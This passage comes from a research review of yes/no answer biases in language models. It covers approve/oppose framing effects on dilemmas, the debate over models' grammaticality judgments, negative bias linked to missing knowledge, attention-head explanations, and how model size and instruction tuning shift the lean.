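| Oppose? | A for no, B for yes | A | A | A | B |

Any two of the four responders give the same answer on exactly four of the eight forms, so a model's match with one column doesn't predict its match with another. The size of each pull is the share of answers that match its column minus the share that don't, on a scale from −1 to +1. For example, a verdict term of +0.42 means the model answered in the affirmative 71% of the time. The word term works the same way for "yes" and "no", so a word term of −0.70 means the model said "yes" only 15% of the time.

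Two models with their reasoning switched off had nearly opposite results:

| Pull | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| To the word "yes" | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| To the option printed first, with "yes" and "no" | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| To the letter A | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| To the affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to most questions, whether they asked if it approved or if it opposed. When the instruction listed "yes" first and "no" last, it said "yes" less than 5% of the time. When it answered with letters instead, it no longer preferred the negative answer, but it favoured B. Its bias was mainly towards the word "no", and to a lesser extent towards the last option. Its letter results are less certain than Luna's because many replies did not fit the required format, which left only 11 dilemmas with complete data.

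Luna would pass a conventional check because its "yes" answers to the approve and oppose questions were nearly balanced. But when the answers were labelled with letters, it favoured the affirmative answer. Huang found the same with four other pairs of labels and at all three levels of reasoning.

In a yes/no question, "yes" is the affirmative verdict, so a general preference for affirmative verdicts should have made Luna answer "yes" more often too. Either a preference for the word "no" cancelled out this effect, or Luna prefers affirmative verdicts only when the prompt assigns answers to labels.

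A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the question also matters. Instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question so that it asked first about one course of action and then about the other. Luna's verdict term with the letters A and B fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is not clearly different from zero, and its word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's word term became stronger, at −0.85. Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no" therefore appears under both designs, while Luna's bias toward the affirmative depends largely on the approve/oppose wording.

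Position effects were less consistent. With "yes" and "no", both Google models favoured the option printed first, and every Claude model with a sizeable effect favoured the last. With other labels, the same model could favour the opposite position, so a tester can't assume that the first option has an advantage.

Reasoning reduced some biases but not others. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, the gap between Sonnet 4.5's approve and oppose answers shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21. Luna's verdict term fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at high effort. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect, but the preference for a particular word remained.

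### Checking the answers against free text

One objection is that "approve" and "oppose" are not true opposites. A person with no firm view could honestly answer "no" to both, so a model that does the same might only be undecided.

Huang therefore also asked the models what they would do without giving them options to choose from. A separate model then recorded which course each reply chose, or that it made no clear commitment. Two such judges, from different companies, both found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. Their 159 disagreements were all about whether a reply had committed to a course, never about which course it chose. This test covered 21 of the 23 configurations.

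The models could therefore choose a course on nearly every dilemma, though the prompt had told them that they must decide. Comparing models that were about equally undecided gives better evidence against the objection. By their numerical ratings of each course, Sonnet 4.5 was close to neutral on all 18 dilemmas and GPT-5.4-mini on 17. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had a word term of −0.70, while GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, had almost none, so indecision alone does not produce a pull to "no".

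The free-text decisions also correlated well with the ratings, with a median of 0.87 across configurations. The yes/no answers correlated equally well once Huang averaged over the opposite forms. These correlations indicate that the models had fairly stable views, which single yes/no answers could misrepresent. However, a correlation would not reveal a bias that shifted the answers to every dilemma by the same amount.

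### From dilemmas to factual questions

Dilemmas have no answer key, and models are often close to undecided about them. Whether the same pulls affect factual questions depends partly on how they interact with certainty. Huang fits the answers with a simple formula:

probability of choosing a course when "yes" selects it = σ((θ + m)/s)

probability of choosing it when "no" selects it = σ((θ − m)/s)

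Here θ is the model's view of the course, taken from its ratings and ranging from −1 to +1. The pull is m, and s describes how gradually the answers change with that view. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

A model with m = −0.3 has a pull to "no". If s = 0.3 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), it chooses the course 27% of the time when "yes" selects it and 73% when "no" does. If it strongly favours the course (θ = 0.9), the figures are 88% and 98%. The same pull changes far fewer answers when the model's preference is strong.

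If factual questions work the same way, with θ standing for how strongly a model takes a claim to be true, the pull should hardly matter for well-known facts and matter most for unfamiliar ones. Biomedical research questions asked without the abstract would then be especially vulnerable to it, and a test full of easy questions could hide a strong pull. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash's measured pulls on the dilemmas were close to zero partly because, according to the formula, it held firm views. Only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it.

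The pulls seem to carry over from one set of dilemmas to another. Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the first 20 dilemmas to predict a word term of −0.44 on ten new ones, five of them about AI, and observed −0.49. However, predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20.

On factual questions, knowing the answer may protect a model from bias less than Huang's formula suggests. In Braun's definition task, Llama 3.3 70B was 91% accurate when asked whether it agreed that a sentence defined a term. When asked whether it disagreed, it gave the same answer for 1,316 of 1,337 sentences, although about half of them were definitions. It may have had trouble with the negative meaning of "disagree", as models do with negated questions in logic tests. That would be a comprehension failure, which the formula doesn't describe.

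*FramingQA* (2026) covers law, medicine and finance, and its results suggest that framing can affect factual answers too. Open models with up to 70 billion parameters could have moderate average accuracy but almost never stay correct across different framings of the same question. The tests used direct answers, in English, to simplified tasks. This inconsistency could come from any of the four tendencies or from misreading the question, so the results don't establish that Huang's pulls are the cause.

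Factual questions have the advantage that a tester can establish a minimum error rate without knowing which answers are wrong. If two questions are exact opposites, the correct answer to one is "yes" and to the other "no", so a model that says "no" to both must be wrong once. A word term of −0.70 on such pairs would mean that at least 35% of the answers were wrong.

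## Whether a wrong answer shows missing knowledge

A model that answers "yes" to nearly every question may have no knowledge of the subject, or it may have knowledge that its answers don't express. The confusion matrix can look the same in both cases. The model needs better information in the first case, but may only need a different question in the second. Linguists argued over this distinction in 2023 and 2024 in a debate about models' knowledge of English grammar.

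### Eighty sentences and a "yes" to most of them

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical. They ran the tests between November 2022 and February 2023, on models far weaker than today's. The test covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. For example, "Gary still perhaps drives to work" counted as ungrammatical because of the order of its adverbs. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which gave 800 answers per model.

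They report each model's accuracy and yes share. Because half the sentences were grammatical, those two figures determine both recalls.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes share | Grammatical sentences right | Ungrammatical sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

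The models differed far more in their bias toward yes than in their knowledge. On these figures, d′ is between about 0.45 and 0.64 for all three, while the criterion ranges from −0.26 to −1.30. With a neutral criterion, text-davinci-003 would still have judged only about 63% of the sentences correctly, so its yes bias hid little knowledge that its answers could otherwise have shown.

Random variation in the answers made the bias toward yes look weaker than it was. When the researchers kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the overall share of yes answers rose from 75% to 85%.

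Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon. They did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and much better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and insensitive to the grammatical violations. The second conclusion is slightly too strong, because even text-davinci-003 answered "yes" less often to the ungrammatical sentences (84%) than to the grammatical ones (95%), and overall accuracy was significantly above chance.

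### Comparing matched sentences

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests more than grammar, because answering it also requires understanding the term "grammatically correct". They instead wrote a counterpart to each test sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability.

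By this measure, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were right almost every time on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on it, with 47.1% correct. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 for both models.

Part of the disagreement was about the answer key. In the original data, participants accepted sentences like the one about Gary in 43% of their judgements, and some people accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun. A model that answers "yes" to such a sentence may be following a usage that many speakers share.

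Hu and colleagues also noticed that people and models had received different instructions. People pressed C for "correct" or N for "not correct", whereas the models could reply freely. When the models were given the people's instruction, the yes bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 remained near chance. Its yes bias had depended on the form of the answer, and removing the bias did not make its answers much more accurate, as the estimate of 63% would suggest. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, outscored the human participants.

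### The rejoinder

In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that different standards for people and models had inflated the models' results. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) expanded on this in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, arguing that people judge one sentence at a time and don't need a matched counterpart. They also argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

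They looked for the best threshold in the data that Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had published. That threshold classified 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, close to the accuracy of the models' original yes/no answers. For 13 other models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the best thresholds reached only 55% to 61%.

Leivada and colleagues also objected to how the other team had scored the replies. One model had not followed the instruction and had written "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which the other team counted as a "C". When Leivada and colleagues counted such replies as wrong, people were again more accurate than the two older models. They accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had done better, but pointed out that the test sentences were online by then and might have entered the training data.

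The failure of a threshold has an explanation that does not require ignorance of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as the product of two things: how likely anyone is to express its message, and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. With s for the sentence, m for the message and g for whether the wording follows the grammar:

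P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

"Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself" is not. A model that has learned the agreement rule may still give the second sentence the higher probability, because "he" is a far more common word than "Cordelia".

Suppose the log-probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a grammatical error always lowers a sentence's log-probability by 5. Comparing matched sentences then gives the right answer every time, but the best single threshold classifies only 60% of sentences correctly. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the dispute, where accuracy is near-perfect on matched pairs and poor with a single threshold.

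The real results are less extreme. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on large sets of English sentences and found about 80% accuracy on matched pairs. For single sentences, the area under the ROC curve was at most 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

### What each method measures

The yes/no question measures the judgement a user would get, including any bias towards "yes". Comparing pairs measures whether a grammatical error lowers a sentence's probability when little else changes. A model can pass the second test and fail the first. Leivada and colleagues suggest instead that models may succeed on pairs simply because well-formed sentences are more common in the training data.

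A model asked directly which of two sentences is correct may choose based on their order, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and reports the accuracy and consistency of the choices.

Two later studies looked for knowledge of grammar inside models instead. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made damaged copies of 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the copies using a model's internal activity, then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled. In six open models, the classifier was better than probability at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when each was judged on its own. It also worked across languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the classifier trained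 on English had an area under the curve of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability.

The classifier was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it was probably not just detecting which messages are likely. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler method on 25 models. They averaged the models' internal states separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then classified new sentences by their position along the line between the two averages. They included the sentences from the original dispute. They found a clear separation that differences in plausibility, factual truth and similar properties could not fully explain.

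These studies weaken the argument that a model knows no grammar if it cannot separate sentences by probability. They do not settle what the three OpenAI models knew, because neither study could examine those models' internal states. A successful classifier also does not prove that a model uses the information when it answers a question.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring factors that can make a model do badly at a task it is able to do. They also warn against dismissing a model's way of solving a task because people do it differently. Both warnings concern what a model has learned, not how far a user can rely on its answers.

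### Sorting questions by what a model knows

Comparing sentence probabilities would work badly for medical facts. "The oil helps eczema" and "The oil does not help eczema" differ in meaning, so a model might assign the first a higher probability merely because people write it more often. Song and colleagues instead tested a model's knowledge about each question, then checked whether its yes/no answers reflected that knowledge.

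The researchers tested GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on questions from PubMedQA and six general-knowledge datasets. To test a model's knowledge on a yes/no question, they asked it to choose between a statement, the opposite statement and "I don't know". The model reasoned step by step but had no text to consult. They repeated this with the options in three different orders and kept only the questions on which the choice stayed the same. On the datasets with short answers, the model could give an answer or reply "Unanswerable".

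This sorted each model's questions into three groups, according to whether the model had correct, wrong or no relevant knowledge. The grouping is imperfect, because a cautious model may answer "I don't know" even when it has the correct knowledge.

The researchers then asked every question both in yes/no form and with two written-out answers, such as "Thrombomodulin influences survival" and "Thrombomodulin does not influence survival". They subtracted the recall of "yes" from the recall of "no", so a positive gap indicates a lean towards "no".

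Suppose a model in the yes/no form gets 80% of the no-items and 40% of the yes-items right, a gap of 0.40. With written-out answers, it gets 65% and 55% right, a gap of 0.10. The score is half the difference between the gaps:

½ × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15

On a balanced test, this number means that the yes/no form adds 15 percentage points of negative answers. The model says "no" to 70% of the questions in that form and chooses the negative answer to 55% in the other form. The score measures only the effect of the form, so a model that leans towards "yes" in both forms can still have a positive score if it leans less in the yes/no form.

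Averaged over the seven datasets, the gaps in the yes/no form were:

| Model | Correct knowledge | Wrong knowledge | No relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.34 | +0.56 | +0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.27 |

All four models leaned towards "no" on average when they had no relevant knowledge, although Mistral barely did. In those cases, Song and colleagues report a positive score in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the models use "no" as a shortcut when they lack the knowledge to answer.

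The group with correct knowledge gives the best evidence that some wrong yes/no answers are failures to express what a model knows. The models had already chosen or named the right answers to these questions. Yet their weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 values, weighted by class size) fell from 0.87 with written-out answers to 0.73 in the yes/no form for Qwen, and from 0.92 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

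### Context, "I don't know" and reasoning

If missing knowledge causes the lean, supplying the knowledge should reduce it. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a text containing the answer. In separate runs, they let the model reply "Unanswerable" or told it to reason step by step. The table gives average scores, calculated from the gaps reported in the paper's appendix, for questions on which the model had no relevant knowledge.

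| Model | Question alone | With a text | With "Unanswerable" allowed | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The text greatly reduced the score for the three models with a clear lean. It also corrected many mistakes, raising GPT-4o's weighted F1 in the yes/no form from 0.58 to 0.84. Missing knowledge therefore caused many of the wrong answers in this group. However, some lean remained, and it was stronger than on questions the models could already answer.

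Many of the "no" answers seem to have meant "unanswerable". Llama first answered "no" when asked whether thrombomodulin, a protein involved in blood clotting, influences survival in a form of colorectal cancer, but it answered "Unanswerable" when given that option. Qwen abandoned about 94% of its "no" answers in this group but fewer than half of its "yes" answers. Some withdrawals were expected because most of these questions were in the group due to the model having declined to answer them before, so the difference between "no" and "yes" is more informative than the withdrawals themselves.

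The option also led models to withdraw correct answers. On questions where Qwen had correct knowledge, it withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers and 9% of its correct "yes" answers. GPT-4o withdrew only 7% and 3%. A tester who adds the option will see fewer unsupported "no" answers but may also lose many correct ones.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the score in most cases, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that reasoning amplifies the bias. One of their examples shows how this could happen. GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When told to reason, it identified the author, found no information that he had studied there, and changed its answer to "no".

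The averages support this interpretation for GPT-4o and Mistral, whose gaps in the yes/no form grew, but not for Qwen. Qwen's yes/no gap in the no-knowledge group fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79, and its score rose only because reasoning removed the lean from its written-out answers.

Rewording a question can improve a model's answers without adding any information. The researchers listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options below the plain yes/no question. This reduced the lean towards "no" in most cases and raised the weighted F1 of every model except Mistral. They attribute the improvement to the model no longer having to write the word "No". A preference for the letter A could also have contributed, since Huang's experiments show that models can strongly favour or avoid it.

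### Why PubMedQA looks different

The averages conceal a reversal on biomedical questions. The appendix gives these gaps for PubMedQA, where a negative number is a lean towards "yes":

| Model | Correct knowledge, yes/no form | Wrong knowledge, yes/no form | No relevant knowledge, yes/no form | No relevant knowledge, written-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.24 (doubtful) | +0.04 |
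| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.13 | +0.17 | +0.74 | +0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.65 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

Mistral and GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" in all three groups, and only Qwen leaned towards "no" throughout. Llama's −0.24 is probably an error, because the average that the same paper reports for Llama implies a gap of about +0.41. Also, with −0.24, only 23 of the 28 scores are positive, or 82%, but the paper reports 85.7%.

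The score can mislead. GPT-4o's score of +0.15 on the PubMedQA questions for which it lacked the relevant knowledge counts as a negative bias, but the model leaned towards "yes" in both forms. The yes/no form only weakened that lean.

We can use the gap and the weighted F1 to reconstruct how the models answered these questions. Mistral answered "yes" to just over 80% of them, whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". Qwen answered "yes" to 14% of the questions where "yes" was correct and 12% of those where "no" was correct. Both were right about half the time. Lack of knowledge made their answers nearly independent of the facts, but it did not determine which answer they mostly gave.

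The group sizes are evidence of another affirmative lean, one that doesn't involve the word "yes". In the knowledge test, a wrong choice on a no-item meant accepting the affirmative statement. Excluding questions where the model said it didn't know, GPT-4o made this mistake on 169 of 244 no-items (69%) and the opposite mistake on 56 of 304 yes-items (18%). Llama's rates were 70% and 22%, and Qwen's were 74% and 23%. Qwen therefore tended to accept affirmative medical statements, but it also tended to write "no" when it lacked knowledge.

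These results are in the same direction as the yes bias that Moëll and colleagues reported on the Swedish version of PubMedQA, where models probably also answered from memory. The agreement is loose because GPT-4o is the only model both studies tested, and the Swedish test allowed "maybe", which GPT-4o may have used often. Song and colleagues also added PubMedQA's automatically labelled questions to small groups, and these follow different rules from the expert-labelled ones.

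Still, the same four models leaned toward "no" on most general-knowledge datasets and mostly toward "yes" on biomedical research titles. The kind of question therefore accounts for at least some of the conflict between published results. The models may lean differently because each answer is a reasonable guess for its kind of question. Someone who knows nothing about a novelist should doubt a specific claim about where the novelist studied, because most such claims would be false. For a question taken from a medical paper's title, "yes" is the better guess because it is the most common answer.

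### Attention to the word "No"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, proposed an explanation for the lean towards "no". Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier tokens and draw more information from those with higher weights. The prompts in this study told the model that it "MUST answer Yes or No", so every head could assign weight to both words. The researchers suspected that some heads give "No" more weight than "Yes" whatever the question, and that this pushes the model towards answering "No".

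They measured this with a negative attention score. For one head, with A(Yes) and A(No) as the weights it gives to the two words, the score is:

Σ [A(Yes) + A(No)] × ln[A(No) / A(Yes)]

The sum runs over the tokens that follow the instruction. If a head gives "No" a weight of 0.12 and "Yes" a weight of 0.04 at one token, that token contributes 0.16 × ln 3, or about 0.18. Equal weights contribute nothing, and a head that gives more weight to "Yes" gets a negative score. The first factor is the combined weight of the two words, so heads that give both little weight hardly affect the total. The model's score is the sum of the scores of all its heads.

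In four small models, this total correlated with the model's confidence in "No" (0.36 to 0.63). The separate lists of the 100 highest-scoring heads for general-knowledge, mathematical and logical questions overlapped by 74% to 80%, which suggests that these heads favour "No" regardless of the topic.

This correlation does not establish that the heads cause the answers. The score sums contributions from every token, so longer questions can have higher scores, and the researchers calculated the correlation across datasets with very different questions. If models also tended to answer "no" to the longer questions, length could explain part of the correlation. When the researchers also accounted for confidence in "Yes", the relationship was no longer significant for Llama.

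Yu and colleagues then retrained a few high-scoring heads to make the model answer "yes", using questions that it could answer when asked openly but wrongly answered "no" in yes/no form. On rephrased school mathematics problems, Mistral's recall of "yes" rose from 16% to 78%, but its accuracy only rose from 50.1% to 51.2%. Its rate of "yes" answers to questions whose correct answer was "no" must therefore have risen from about 15% to 75%. The training changed which answer the model favored but barely improved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

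This is evidence that changing the heads can change the answers, but not that the heads were the original cause. Every training example had the answer "yes", so training other parts of the model might have had a similar effect. Retraining randomly chosen heads generally gave worse results, which supports the choice of heads. However, the researchers say the causes and mechanisms need further study.

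Later measurements by Song and colleagues fit the proposed mechanism only partly. They divided the score by the number of tokens, which removes the advantage of long prompts. Supplying a text greatly reduced both this average and the lean. But Mistral's average was positive even on questions where it leaned towards "yes". One of the two models with the strongest lean towards "no" leaned much more strongly when it lacked relevant knowledge, yet its average was slightly lower on those questions (5.71) than on questions where it had correct knowledge (5.88). A more direct test would force the selected heads to give "Yes" and "No" equal weight, without retraining the model, and count how many answers change.

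## Whether model size or training changes the lean

The four models that Song and colleagues tested leaned in different directions on the same questions, so part of the lean must come from the models. Models differ in training data and in size, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). A larger model might lean less because it can answer more questions without falling back on a default. Further training might weaken a lean, or create one if most of the training examples have the same answer.

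### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

Hasan and colleagues made the widest comparison by size. They generated 14,320 short prompts, such as "Savir must be at the party", followed by a question about whether Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", because whatever must be the case is also probable. In other prompts the conclusion does not follow, as when Savir only "might" be at the party, so the answer is "no". Every question also has negated versions, such as "Is it false that…?", with the opposite answer.

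Only nine of the 29 models had a lower recall above 0.5, the score expected from a coin flip. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, had the highest at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642. The smallest Qwen 3 model had a lower recall of 0.095 because it answered "yes" to more than nine in ten questions, yet its accuracy was 54.8%.

The table gives the bias (recall of "yes" minus recall of "no") for three model families. Hasan and colleagues report the overall figure, and their detailed results can be used to calculate separate figures for plain and negated questions.

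| Model | Accuracy | Bias, all questions | Bias, plain questions | Bias, negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 54.8% | +0.84 | +0.97 | +0.72 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 51.7% | +0.53 | +0.70 | +0.36 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56.9% | −0.57 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59.9% | +0.28 | +0.54 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 60.5% | −0.39 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.8% | −0.17 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 50.0% | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.14 |
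| Gemma 3 1B | 53.7% | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.9% | +0.19 | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | −0.02 | +0.36 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% | +0.03 | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 59.0% | −0.66 | −0.54 | −0.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.8% | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.36 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.4% | −0.13 | +0.23 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.39 |

In each family, one of the two smallest models has the largest bias. The rank correlation between size and the strength of the bias is −0.89 in Qwen 3, and with six sizes a correlation that strong would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The correlations in Gemma 3 (−0.60) and Gemma 4 (−0.40) come from five and four sizes and could easily be chance. In OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, by contrast, the larger version had the stronger bias, at −0.32 with 120 billion parameters compared with −0.23 with 20 billion.

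Model size does not predict the direction of the lean. Qwen 3 switches direction three times as size increases, and Gemma 4 leans towards "no" at every size. The result for Qwen's 4B model may be an artefact, because it was the only Qwen model that the researchers forced to choose between "yes" and "no". Without it, the smaller Qwen models lean towards "yes" and the larger ones towards "no".

DeepSeek-R1 may follow the same trend as the other families, although its measured biases of +0.39, +0.82 and +0.73 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters do not. The smallest model often gave no usable answer, and counting such replies as wrong shrinks the difference between its two recalls. If the unusable replies fell evenly on both kinds of question, the biases on the answered questions would be about +1.00, +0.92 and +0.75, which fits the trend, though even the largest model would have a strong yes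 bias.

Better knowledge can shrink the recall gap on its own, so sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) help show what changed. From the smallest to the largest Qwen 3 model, d′ rises from about 0.22 to 0.97, and c moves from about −1.42 to +0.25, which means the larger model is much less ready to say "yes". With c fixed at −1.42, the increase in d′ would have reduced the gap only from 0.84 to about 0.80. In Gemma 4, by contrast, d′ rises from about 0.36 to 1.58 between E4B and 31B, while c barely changes (0.25 and 0.34). These estimates are rough because they pool plain and negated questions.

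Pooling plain and negated questions can also hide opposite leans. Gemma 3 12B looked neutral overall, but it leaned towards "yes" on plain questions and about equally towards "no" on negated ones. Pooled results can make comparisons between generations misleading too. Gemma 4 31B had a larger overall bias than the older Gemma 3 27B, but on plain questions Gemma 4 31B had no bias and Gemma 3 27B leaned towards "yes".

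Part of the lean towards "no" on negated questions may come from the answer key. Knowing that Savir might be at the party doesn't settle whether he probably will be. A careful reader could therefore answer "no" both to "Is it true that it is probable?" and to "Is it false that it is probable?", but the key lists "yes" for the second. Asking whether the conclusion is valid or invalid avoids this problem. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on the valid/invalid questions and 85% on the true/false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same on both (84% and 83%), so the key can't explain every model's results.

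### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues also wrote the same negation in two ways, using "incorrect" or "invalid" in half of the questions in this comparison and "not correct" or "not valid" in the other half. Both halves have the same answer key, with "yes" correct for about 27% of the questions.

| Model | Yes share, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Yes share, "not correct" or "not valid" | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" |
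|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.9% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.5% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.0% | 66.4% | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.1% | 56.5% | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 37.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 82.7% | 88.2% | 35.1% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 98.3% | 98.3% | 26.1% | 25.9% |

Gemma 4 12B leaned towards "no" with one of these wordings and strongly towards "yes" with the other, so a researcher who tested only one would have missed the reversal. By comparison, replacing the letters X and Y with people's names changed accuracy by less than five points for 23 of the 29 models.

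The models may have interpreted "Is it not correct that…?" in its everyday sense, as a request to confirm that something is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. If so, the answer key for these questions should be reversed, and Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rises from 17.5% to 82.5%. Its many "yes" answers would then come from a reasonable interpretation rather than a preference for the word. The wording hardly affected the smallest Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 because they answered "yes" to nearly everything.

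Models also did poorly on questions phrased "Does it not follow that…?" Average accuracy across all models was 29.2%, compared with 49% to 58% for the other negated forms in the main test. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Even without a negation, a small change to a question can reverse a model's answers. The fact that two events are each probable does not imply that both will probably happen. Qwen 3 14B rejected this inference every time when the events were two people attending the same party, but only 4% of the time when they were one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Its overall bias of −0.39 averages over questions like these, on which it leaned in opposite directions.

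### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using eight pairs from four families of open models: Falcon, Qwen 1.5, MPT and OLMo. Each model was tested on 2,100 standalone questions and 2,056 questions with context, and "yes" was correct for half of each set. The questions were given first without and then with an instruction and two worked examples, one answered "yes" and one "no".

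The table shows how tuning changed the bias, measured as the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" answers. Cohen's d expresses the same change in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 or more is a large effect.

| Questions | Prompt | Average change in bias | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | Question only | −0.156 | 1.31 |
| Standalone | Two examples | −0.146 | 0.84 |
| With context | Question only | −0.040 | 0.29 |
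| With context | Two examples | −0.166 | 0.74 |

A change of −0.156 brings the yes share about eight percentage points closer to half. Bhatt and Ivanova describe all four changes as reductions in bias, which is correct only if they compared the strength of each bias and ignored its direction. They imply that they did this but do not state it. For a model that already leaned towards "no", a negative change in the signed figure would mean a stronger lean.

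The evidence for a reduction is also weaker than the effect sizes suggest. With eight models in each group, each d has a standard error of about 0.5 if we treat the groups as independent. Only the d of 1.31 is then clearly larger than chance would produce, although all four changes are in the same direction.

With the same questions and prompt, all four models in a family, base and tuned, leaned the same way. Changing the questions or the prompt could reverse the lean of a whole family. On the standalone questions, the MPT models leaned slightly towards "yes" when the prompt contained only the question and towards "no" when it also included two examples. The Falcon models reversed in the same way on the questions with context.

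Instruction tuning had almost no effect on the lean of a newer model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using 327 proposals that experts had rated. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B called far too many proposals sound, both before and after instruction tuning. The "aggressive" prompt in the table made its judgments much harsher.

| Version and prompt | Recall of sound proposals | Recall of unsound proposals |
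|---|---|---|
| Base, standard prompt | 92.5% | 19.0% |
| Tuned, standard prompt | 92.8% | 19.2% |
| Base, aggressive prompt | 3.4% | 98.7% |
| Tuned, aggressive prompt | 17.2% | 89.3% |

The paper concludes that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only cause of this optimism. The new prompt had a far larger effect than tuning. In the base model, it moved the criterion from about −1.16 to +2.03, while d′ fell only from about 0.56 to 0.40. Neither version distinguished the proposals well, so the prompt mainly determined which answer each version gave. The tuned version's criterion moved less, which is some evidence that tuning makes a lean harder to shift with a prompt. The models were judging quality, so the result may not hold for yes/no questions about facts.

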